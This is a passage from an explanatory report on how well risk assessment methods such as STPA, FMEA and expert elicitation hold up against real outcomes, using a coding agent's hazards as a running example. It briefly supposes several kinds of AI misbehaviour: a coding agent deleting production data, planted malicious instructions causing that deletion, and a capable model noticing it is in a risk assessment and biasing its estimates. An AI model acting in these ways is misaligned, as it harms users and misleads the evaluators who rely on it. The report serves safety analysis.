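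Only the scores have this problem. A weight has no correct value, so the team can ask several managers for weights without calibration.

The solution is to replace the criterion with something people can count. Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, had this problem with damage to a company's reputation, which has no natural unit, so they asked experts what proportion of customers would leave for a competitor after an attack. The experts give several quantiles, and the analyst fits a distribution to them, then multiplies by the company's market share and the size of the market to convert the result into money. This measure omits some of what people mean by reputation, such as the effect on recruitment, but the company can later check the estimate by counting the customers who left.

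The software team could restate its own criteria in the same way:

| Criterion | A quantity with a true value |
|---|---|
| Finds interaction hazards | Share of the next 20 incidents caused by interactions that a trained two-person team would have listed in five working days |
| Repeatability | Share of one team's hazards that a second trained team, working separately, also lists |
| Low effort | Person-hours from the first meeting to the finished hazard list |
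| Usability | Share of newly trained analysts who finish a standard case in five days without help |

In the question about the first quantity, the organiser has to specify which incidents count, where they will come from and how closely an entry must match one. If "agent deletes data" counts as a match for the loss of PocketOS's backups, almost any method will score well. The organiser also has to specify how much training and time the analysts get, because STPA's results when its inventors use it are weak evidence of how well the company's own analysts would do. Finding out which experts were right then requires a separate study to collect the lists and the incidents.

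Restating a criterion improves the ranking even before the experts answer. Suppose the panel's 90% range for the first quantity is 15% to 60% for STPA and 10% to 45% for FMEA. The original scores of 5 and 2 suggested a large, certain difference. The ranges show that the experts think STPA is probably better but would not be very surprised if it were worse. The team can use the panel's distributions in the acceptability analysis described earlier, instead of one analyst's guess at how far off each score might be.

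Restating the criteria also lets the team write relevant seed questions. Williams and colleagues relay advice to prefer predictions to questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field to those from a neighbouring field, though own-field questions are harder to write. The team could ask how many hazards two analysts will both list in a pilot next week, or how many hours the pilot will take. To keep the questions reasonably independent, it should draw them from different methods, analysts and systems.

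### Panels in AI risk modelling

The AI projects that have used expert panels asked them about risks, not methods, but their experience still shows what to expect when experts estimate something new.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted the IDEA protocol in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create malware successfully with the help of a language model. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and for each one assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. Without a language model, the probability was 25%. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They worked in two groups in a two-hour online workshop. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half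 for revision.

The experts thought that the language models of the time raised the probability to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But Lorenz and Fritz later calculated that the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points per task, which is more than the 5 to 10 points that the experts attributed to the models then available. Both groups had the same materials and followed the same steps. If the organisers had convened only one group, they would not have known that a second would answer so differently. A team that can recruit eight experts to score methods might learn more from two panels of four than from one panel of eight.

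Part of the spread came from how experts read the question. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts from the pilot's results after conversations confirmed that both had misread it. Excluding them was reasonable, but organisers who do this should check how every expert read the question. If they check only the outliers, they will remove disagreement along with the misunderstandings.

For a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors in a ransomware scenario at five levels of AI capability. The experts worked in their own time and met between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According to the team's methodology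 paper, such panels can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The difference gives the software team a mild reason to ask about shares rather than counts. One expert apparently ignored the baseline in the briefing and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

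The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as you might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so evidently only some experts took disagreement as a reason for doubt. The test measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

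Neither study used performance weights. The larger one in effect weighted experts equally, since each had the same chance of being drawn in the simulation. The closest thing to a seed question was a check on one reviewer of the baseline figures. Murray and colleagues sent this reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and could spot a planted error, but not that the nine genuine figures were right, and one reviewer is a very small sample.

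### Experts built from language models

Experts who know both AI and another field are scarce, so several groups have tried simulating them. They give a language model invented professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ask for an estimate from each. Murray and colleagues found that, for their ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Total risk is calculated by multiplying these estimates together, so the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

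Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, in effect seed questions. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from descriptions and the other agents' results. With two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks, so the estimates had relied on information the models already had about the agents.

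These are good results for a well-documented subject, but they may not carry over to questions about risk assessment methods, where far less data exists. On the malware questions from the human pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel was on average 5 points from one human group. This is weak evidence that the panel was accurate, because the two human groups were 16.6 points apart and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

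The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. On the benchmark questions, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Different personas on the same model also gave similar estimates. In a replication of the ransomware study, their estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after one round of feedback. Estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced the difference. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

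If a company asked such a panel to score STPA and FMEA, every member would draw on the same published literature, much of it by people who promote one of the methods. The panel's scores might therefore closely match the methods' reputations, even if those reputations are wrong.

Simulated experts may be more useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of 550,000 dollars. One question asked how much a victim pays when they do pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 165,000 dollars, the product of the two figures. Two human experts had also misread the question in the pilot. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. A rerun like this costs very little, so an organiser could find ambiguities before taking up human experts' time.

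### What would the answers be checked against?

A workshop of 22 experts discussed much of this, and Jackson and colleagues published its conclusions in September 2026. Participants considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but thought few people understand both AI and the field in question. They saw skilled forecasters as a possible partial substitute, but left open whether forecasters could judge something as technical as how much a language model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some had doubts about simulated experts, although there was strong interest in testing them.

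Simulated experts raise a concern about circularity, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust a language model's estimate even if its record is as good as a human panel's. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated and human experts under human oversight.

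The hardest problem Jackson and colleagues describe applies to human panels as well. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes to check an estimate against, and the estimate is meant to help prevent it. Human panels also disagree too much to be a good standard for judging simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues think expert opinion is used heavily partly to make up for tests that measure the wrong things, and they warn that relying on it too much shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They propose partial checks, such as testing one component of a risk model at a time or seeing whether the model's conclusions hold when the inputs change.

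A panel's estimate of what a method would catch is easier to check for a coding agent, because smaller failures, such as a deleted table or a leaked password, can serve as the outcomes. This works only if the company records those failures and has kept its analysts' hazard list. For a risk like loss of control, the estimate may remain an opinion, because the failures needed to test it are ones everyone hopes will never happen.

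## Do different analysts and different methods find the same hazards?

An expert panel can only estimate what a method would find. Researchers can also test the method by having people apply it to a system and comparing the hazards they list. The trials so far cover trains, cars, aircraft, mines, manual work and chemical storage, and the system most like an AI agent was an automated vehicle. These trials are better evidence of how much analysts differ than of which method suits a coding agent.

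### One method against another

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with the help of 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system:

| System | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
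|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision warning | Group A | Group C | Group B |

With this rotation, a group that was better at safety analysis would help all three methods equally. Before each task, the students trained in the method for two hours. They then had two hours to write software safety requirements (for example, that the train doors must stay shut while the train is moving) and merge their individual lists into one.

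| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest. The differences in the first column are statistically significant, although each average comes from only three lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA the least efficient method because they judge efficiency by time alone, but the STPA groups listed about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have listed more with more time.

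The first column, labelled "recall" in the paper, gives each method's share of everything the three methods listed. Recall in the usual sense would require an independent list of hazards to find, and there was none. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement or shared requirements counted once for each method. With the second way of counting, three identical lists would score a third each, and so would three equally long lists with nothing in common. The experiment therefore shows which method produced more requirements, but not whether the methods found the same ones.

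The second column is less sensitive to repetition, since ten versions of one type of requirement count once. In that column, STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven percentage points. Even that may overstate STPA's advantage, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their list of types partly from a classification of control flaws by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. One of the three people who piloted the experiment was also developing software to support STPA. The students, however, did not know the hypotheses.

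The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The abstract also reports no significant difference in applicability, but in the detailed results the students rated STPA significantly more applicable than FMEA for identifying software safety requirements (p = 0.003).

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found closer agreement on a different system, one that warns a car's driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, they concluded from a qualitative comparison that the two methods gave similar results. Their broad version of FMEA covered software defects, interface errors, timing and attackers, so it differs considerably from the FMEA that Carlucci and colleagues rejected for taking components one at a time. Sulaman had also led the earlier study that supplied the STPA results, so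 knowledge of those results may have influenced the FMEA.

Other comparisons look at whether users accept a method. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered all four for automatic emergency braking and evaluated them with a model of why people accept and use new technology. This can help a manager predict whether engineers will adopt a method, but engineers may adopt one that misses hazards. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* considered both effectiveness and user acceptance when comparing four methods, including STPA and FMECA, across three kinds of automated or remote-controlled mining operation.

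### What a longer list is worth

Part of the difference in length comes from the forms that analysts fill in. As Sulaman and colleagues describe STPA, the analyst asks four questions about each control action. Could harm follow if nobody gives the command, if someone gives an unsafe one, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long? Ten commands therefore lead to 40 questions. For a coding agent's delete command, the answers might include these:

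- The agent deletes a table that customers are still using.
- The agent deletes old data before the new backup has finished.
- The deletion stops halfway and leaves the records inconsistent.

An FMEA analyst might cover all of this in one entry, "delete function removes the wrong data". The count would then favor STPA three to one, although both analysts have noticed that deletion is dangerous. The extra detail is useful if it leads to a different safeguard, such as making every deletion wait for the backup. If the company plans to remove the agent's permission to delete anything, the single FMEA entry is enough.

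A count also ignores severity, and a diligent analyst using a poor method may find more hazards than a tired one using a good method. Someone also has to decide which entries are duplicates and which are real hazards, and it is difficult to do this neutrally for a method one has spent years developing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake and found hazards that the aerospace industry's standard process had omitted. Leveson developed STPA, so the result would be more convincing from a team that had expected the standard process to do better.

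*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest sign that a longer list of risks isn't necessarily more accurate. It compared STPA with two other methods that treat work as a connected system. In EAST-BL, analysts map the links between tasks, people and information, then consider what happens if a link breaks. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks in individual tasks, then for new risks that emerge when those risks interact. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity when measured against a reference analysis, and the differences in validity were not statistically significant. STPA's longer lists therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the methods are equally accurate.

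### The same method in different hands

Hulme and colleagues also compared each analyst's first results with the same analyst's results on a second occasion. Reliability was again weak to moderate for all three methods, with no significant differences among them. If the software team's only analyst repeated an STPA, the second list could easily lead to different safeguards.

That study did not measure agreement between different analysts. The closest substitute is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, in which practitioners analysed the fatal Uber collision. They were explaining an accident that had already happened, which is easier in some ways than imagining one. One of the methods, STAMP-CAST, uses the same theory of accidents as STPA. AcciMap arranges contributory factors by level, from equipment up to government, and draws links between them, while AcciNet attaches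 the factors to a network of tasks. The table gives Matthews coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (30 people, mean) | Different analysts (10 people, median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The researchers treat 0.8 as a strong correlation, and no method came near it, even though everyone had received the contributory factors in advance.

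Analysts were least consistent when identifying links between factors. When they used AcciMap to place a factor at a level of the system, they repeated their own choice 76% of the time and matched a colleague's 57% of the time. For links, the figures were 36% and 27%. Only four of the 30 analysts reproduced their own links at a moderate to high rate. This is a problem for system-based methods, because their main claimed advantage is that they reveal how hazards arise between components.

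STAMP-CAST's lead in agreement between analysts deserves some caution. Its users received a finished control structure and had 17 factors to assign, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet. In a real STPA, analysts have to draw the control structure themselves, and Carlucci and colleagues expected the results to differ. The significance tests also make the lead look more certain than it is, because they use 90 comparisons per method, counting each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten analysts twice.

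*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also summarises an earlier study that compared four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, in which analysts had to find the causal factors themselves. Analyses using STAMP-CAST shared 65% of causal factors and those using AcciMap shared 38%, but the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. Some of the difference between methods may come from wording, because they describe causes in different terms and someone has to decide whether two descriptions match. Even so, an organisation that commissioned only one analysis would have received a very different explanation depending on the method.

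Low agreement with experts is also common. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared users' analyses from the same three accident methods with an expert analysis and judged the results unsatisfactory.

### Does it help to pool several lists?

*Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, reports that individual users of Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but that their pooled results were significantly better. Dallat and Salmon wrote the expert analysis themselves, and other specialists reviewed it. The pooled list therefore came closer to the researchers' own view of the system, but not necessarily closer to the truth. A further review by specialists suggested that some of the participants' "false alarms" may be credible risks that the expert analysis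 had left out.

Pooling analysts' lists can catch many hazards that a single analyst would miss. Suppose a coding agent has 50 real hazards, and each of five analysts finds 15 of them but also lists 10 things that are not hazards. If every hazard is equally easy to find and the analysts work independently, the chance that all five miss a given hazard is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Together they should find about 42 of the 50.

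But some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose each analyst has a 55% chance of spotting each of 25 obvious hazards and a 5% chance of spotting each of 25 obscure ones. Each analyst still finds 15 on average, but the pooled list now contains only about 30, including nearly all the obvious hazards and about six of the obscure ones. If the analysts' false alarms are all different, the list also contains 50 false alarms, so precision falls from 60% to about 38%. Pooling works best on hazards that somebody was fairly likely to notice anyway. It also makes it misleading to compare methods used by different numbers of analysts. Five people's pooled FMEA could easily find more hazards than one person's STPA, even if STPA were the better method.

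### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Two European exercises tested whole risk analyses, from the list of hazards to the final numbers. In each exercise, separate teams assessed the same ammonia store. The first ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. Its aims included comparing methods, models, data and procedures, according to its record on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A second exercise, with seven teams, ran from 1998 to 2001 to trace those causes.

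*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the second exercise. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. The seven teams chose their own methods for identifying hazards, including HAZOP, checklists and diagrams similar to fault trees. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events.

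This is the most encouraging result in these trials, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn against reading too much into it because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and ways to prevent them. A planner who wants to know whether the tank could burst can ignore much of the detail, but the software team needs it to decide which safeguards to build.

The teams agreed much less about how often the events would happen. Six teams estimated yearly frequencies for a shared set of 11 events. The organisers then removed some of the differences by giving everyone the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the events, before and after that change.

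| Event | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's connection to the unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's connection to the unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Nearly all the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe came from differences in what the teams thought they were assessing. Some considered 10 metres of pipe and others as much as 900. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, another for 8,000.

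For the truck connection, one team split the failure into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found data for the first but had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the highest would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It might still be the most accurate of the six, since trucks do sometimes move by accident and the exercise did not check the estimates against accident records.

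They describe the remaining spread as generally a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck connection. Their figures contain other exceptions, including the ship connection and the truck tank, where the spread widened. Even when two teams took failure rates for a rupture of the refrigerated tank from the same source, they chose figures that differed by a factor of 50.

Estimates of the damage also varied, partly because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that its whole contents escaped into the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof would break. For a ruptured pressurised tank, the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town using these results to decide where to allow housing would have drawn very different maps depending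 on which team it hired.

Lauridsen and colleagues found more agreement on the order of the events. All six teams ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. Agreement on order may be enough for someone who only wants to know which risk to address first. But the agreement was sensitive to the assumptions. Under the common assumptions, one team's estimate for the truck tank rose more than 600-fold, and the rupture went from that team's least likely event to its fourth most likely.

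Analysts of a coding agent could also disagree over details like the pipe length. One might count every task that has write access to production, and another only the tasks that issue a delete command. They might also disagree about whether "destroyed database" includes a database that the company restores within an hour. Analysts of AI agents have little comparable to the ammonia teams' handbooks of failure rates and established models of how gas spreads, so their estimates would probably differ at least as much.

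### Team or method?

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared Net-HARMS, EAST-BL, FRAM and STPA with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. Each of the four analysts used only one method, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was the most skilled.

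In a design like this, the gap between two results has two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = (\text{method}_A - \text{method}_B) + (\text{team}_A - \text{team}_B)$$

The trial measures only the combined effect of method and team. No statistical technique can separate the two, because each method appears with only one team. Differences between teams can be large. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a healthcare study in which three teams all used AcciMap and identified 15, 31 and 21 causal links. If each team had used a different method, the same counts could have looked like evidence that one method finds twice as many links as another.

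The same problem affects studies that find no difference between methods. A skilled FMEA analyst can make up for a weakness in FMEA, so similar results on one car system do not show that FMEA and STPA are equally good. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's rotation controls for general skill, but not for a group that happened to be especially suited to STPA, and three groups are too few for such differences to average out.

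Sometimes the analysts' working shows whether a disagreement comes from the analysts or the method. The seventh ammonia team counted how many independent failures an event would require, instead of estimating its frequency, and treated events that needed more failures as less likely. It put the failure of a ship's connection to the unloading arm among the least likely events, while four of the other six teams ranked it as the most likely. It put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, while the other six had it near the bottom. Only one team used this method, but the method probably caused the reversal. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting safeguards ignores how strong each one is, and three weak safeguards may fail more often than one strong one.

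This supports the reply by Carlucci and colleagues that qualitative methods are meant to make judgements open to audit rather than identical. Lauridsen and colleagues likewise ask analysts to report their assumptions clearly so that the authorities can track and evaluate them. In their exercise, the organisers could explain most of a 20,000-fold disagreement about a pipe because the teams had written down its length.

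But the organisers knew to look at the length because they had several analyses to compare. Someone who read only one team's report would have seen a pipe length of 10 metres, or of 900, and had little reason to question it. The software team's audit trail will be much more useful if a second analyst assesses the same coding agent before seeing the first analyst's list.

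## What happened when other industries compared methods with real outcomes?

Most of the trials described so far used another analyst's work as the standard. A few researchers in nuclear power, road traffic and medicine have compared predictions with what people later did, or with records of what had gone wrong. None of them studied AI, so their results are weak evidence about which method suits a coding agent, but their study designs are more useful for studying AI.

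### Thirteen methods and fourteen crews

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely a control room crew is to fail at a task during an emergency. Earlier tests had mostly compared HRA methods with one another, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. The international study compared the methods' predictions with how 14 crews of licensed operators performed in simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the overall results in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

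Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research organisations made the predictions. One team used two methods and two teams used the same method, so there were 14 analyses using 13 methods. The organisers kept the groups from seeing one another's results. The crews did not know what accidents to expect, the simulator staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate assessment group reviewed the predictions before it learned how the crews had performed.

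There were two kinds of accident, each with an easy and a hard version. In the first, a tube breaks and radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling loop into a steam generator. In the easy version, radiation alarms point to the leak. In the hard version, a steam pipe breaks at the same time and the radiation readings fail. In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to switch to emergency cooling before the generators run dry. Under the procedure, the crew should switch when the water level in two of the three generators falls below 12%. In the hard version, two of the three gauges stick just above 12%, so a crew that follows them would never switch.

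The teams predicted 15 precisely defined failures. These are the results for seven of them:

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator in time | Easy version | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the leaking steam generator in time | Hard version | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Panel shows the valve as open | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Panel wrongly shows it as closed | 7 of 7 |
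| Start emergency cooling before the generators run dry | Easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators run dry | Hard version | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within the next 25 minutes | Hard version, after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 |

(Simulator problems reduced the sample for emergency cooling to 10 crews.)

The two relief valve results are especially useful because the leak was the same and only the panel differed. A company could run a similar comparison with its coding agent by giving half the human reviewers a dashboard that wrongly shows that a backup succeeded.

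The teams' probabilities for the same failure varied widely, typically by a factor of about 100 for the broken tube and 10 or slightly more for the lost water supply, even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest. Taken together, the predictions mostly separated hard tasks from easy ones, but many teams gave probabilities that were too low for the hardest tasks. No method consistently did better than the others. No method was consistently cautious either, and the NRC points out that this undermines the common regulatory practice of using a supposedly conservative method as a first screen.

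Many teams were also too pessimistic about the last row of the table. HRA analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again, but all seven crews recovered in the simulator. Once the generators were dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to spot. AI risk modellers who multiply the probabilities of successive steps also have to estimate how one failure changes the odds of the next, and new information can lower those odds as well as raise them.

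### Why the assessors wanted reasons

Each team had to submit a failure probability, the factors that would make a task hard, and a description of how a crew might fail. The assessors gave these explanations more weight than the probabilities, partly because 14 crews are too few to test a small probability. If no crew fails in 14 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 0.0001 to 0.13. That result would be consistent with both a prediction of 1 in 1,000 and a prediction of 1 in 10, because crews that fail one time in ten would get through 14 attempts without a failure about 23% of the time.

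Crews can also succeed by accident. Three crews started emergency cooling in time despite the stuck gauges. Two of them had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which is a separate signal to start cooling. The third noticed the faulty gauges, but it had extra time because it had been slow at an earlier step, and an expert rated its performance 1 out of 5. Simply counting these as three successes makes the task look easier than it was.

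The assessors translated every team's terms into a common vocabulary so they could compare the teams' reasons. They checked whether each team had named the difficulties that crews experienced, and whether it had named any that never appeared. Some methods ask analysts to describe how a crew could go wrong, and these stories often matched what crews did. Other methods ask analysts to rate a fixed list of factors, such as stress and training, and teams using them tended to miss causes that were not on the list. But better stories did not reliably lead to better probabilities, and some teams identified the right problem but still gave a low probability.

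The same requirement would help with a coding agent. Suppose an analyst lists "agent deletes production data" as a risk, expecting an attacker to cause it by planting malicious instructions, and the agent later deletes the data because someone left an old password in a file. Counting matching entries would give the analyst full credit, even though safeguards against the attacker would not have prevented the deletion.

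Judging reasons brings opinion back into the test. The assessors ranked the tasks by difficulty through group consensus, using near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. They also had ties to the entrants. One of the report's authors, Pamela Nelson, was on a prediction team, and several other authors worked for organisations that had submitted predictions. An AI company could reduce this problem by removing the names of teams and methods before anyone scores the entries, although an experienced assessor will still recognise an STPA.

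The study compared predictions with what crews did in a simulator, which differed from a real control room. Three people did the work of a larger crew, using screens instead of their own plant's panels. Some deadlines were stricter than those in an ordinary safety study, so a crew could "fail" and still bring the plant under control. The prediction teams would normally have visited the plant and interviewed the operators, but here they could do neither. They also discussed some results from the first accident at a workshop before they analysed the second. This helped them learn, but it made the second round a less clean test of the methods. Anyone copying the design mainly to compare methods should hold back all results until the last prediction is in.

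### Several teams for each method

The international study could not show whether good predictions came from the method or the team, because nearly every method had only one team. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) had several teams apply each method and compared their predictions with how crews performed in a US plant's simulator. Teams using the same method may disagree because the teams differ or because the method's instructions are open to interpretation. The comparison let the researchers separate the effects of analysts from those of methods and identify the parts of each method that analysts applied differently.

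The methods that appeared in both studies showed largely the same strengths and weaknesses in the second as in the first. This makes it less likely that the first study's conclusions resulted only from which team happened to use which method.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the US study's three scenarios. In one, a pump shows full flow while an open valve diverts the water away from the steam generators. The study's weakness was that it had only four crews. If crews fail a task a third of the time, all four will succeed about 20% of the time. The US study is therefore weaker evidence about outcomes than the international one, but better evidence about analysts.

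An AI company can more easily have both for its software, but human reviewers are as scarce as reactor operators. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.3%. But runs that share a prompt and a database may all succeed or fail for the same reason, in which case 1,000 runs provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

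### A trivial rule that beat the traffic model

The FRAM test on overtaking, described earlier, also took place in a simulator. Grabbe and colleagues used the model to predict which parts of a driver's performance would vary more than usual when another car misbehaved. They compared these predictions with both driving data, such as speed and lane position, and the drivers' own ratings of how well they had judged things like distance.

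When the car ahead braked and weaved, the model implied that 23 of the 28 functions tested would change and the other five would not. In the basic scenario without time pressure, 22 of the 23 changed, but so did the other five, so the predictions were right for 22 of 28 functions, or 79%. When the oncoming cars drove faster, the predictions were right for 8 of 15 functions, or 53%.

These figures overstate the model's performance. Predicting a change in every function, without using FRAM, would have scored 96% in the first case and 60% in the second. The model's Matthews coefficients were −0.09 and 0.05, about what chance would give. Grabbe and colleagues chose not to use this measure, partly because they considered it too harsh for a model with such a wide scope.

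The test may also have been unfair to the model. A car that weaves about probably affects almost everything the driver behind it does, so the model had few chances to correctly predict what would stay the same. It is also hard to disturb one function without directly disturbing others. The researchers tested the effects of only two of the model's 210 main functions and concluded that their approach suits calibrating a FRAM model but not validating one.

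The most useful feature to copy is that the model also had to predict what would not change. For example, a team could slow down a coding agent's testing tool and ask analysts which later steps will get worse and which will not. The disturbance should be mild enough to leave some steps unaffected. The team should compare every score with that of a trivial rule and check that the disturbance worked. Grabbe and colleagues gave half their drivers a countdown, but those drivers reported no more time pressure than the rest.

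### FMEA against hospital incident reports

Hospitals have tested FMEA against their own incident records. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers tested the teams' results for four kinds of validity.

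To test face validity, a researcher followed pharmacists for two weeks, watched nurses prepare the drugs and drew a separate chart of the process. Its main steps matched those in the teams' charts. This was the most favourable result, but it shows only that the teams knew how the work was done.

To test content validity, the researchers sent the analysis to 56 professionals who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, even after weekly reminders. One questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. Another disagreed with some of the scores and named failures the teams had left out, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight. The third had no complaints. An AI company that plans to have outsiders review its hazard lists should probably book and pay them in advance.

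The test of criterion validity used 22 relevant reports from the trust's incident database. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The teams also gave failures much higher severity ratings than the staff who reported similar incidents, and expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the reporters expected about once a year. These severity and frequency estimates are opinions on both sides, though. The reporters had seen how each case turned out, while the teams may have been imagining the worst.

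To assess construct validity, Shebl and colleagues examined FMEA's arithmetic. FMEA multiplies ratings for severity, probability and detectability, but each rating shows only an order. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. Multiplying such ratings would distort the priorities even if a team had listed every possible failure.

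The incident database was a poor benchmark. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems captured about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. If the same share applied here, the 22 reports would represent more than 360 incidents, and nobody knows whether the teams would have identified 59% of those too. The reports also predated the teams' 2009 meetings, so the comparison did not test prediction. If anything, the timing should have helped the teams, since their members could have known about the incidents.

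### What the radiotherapy teams missed

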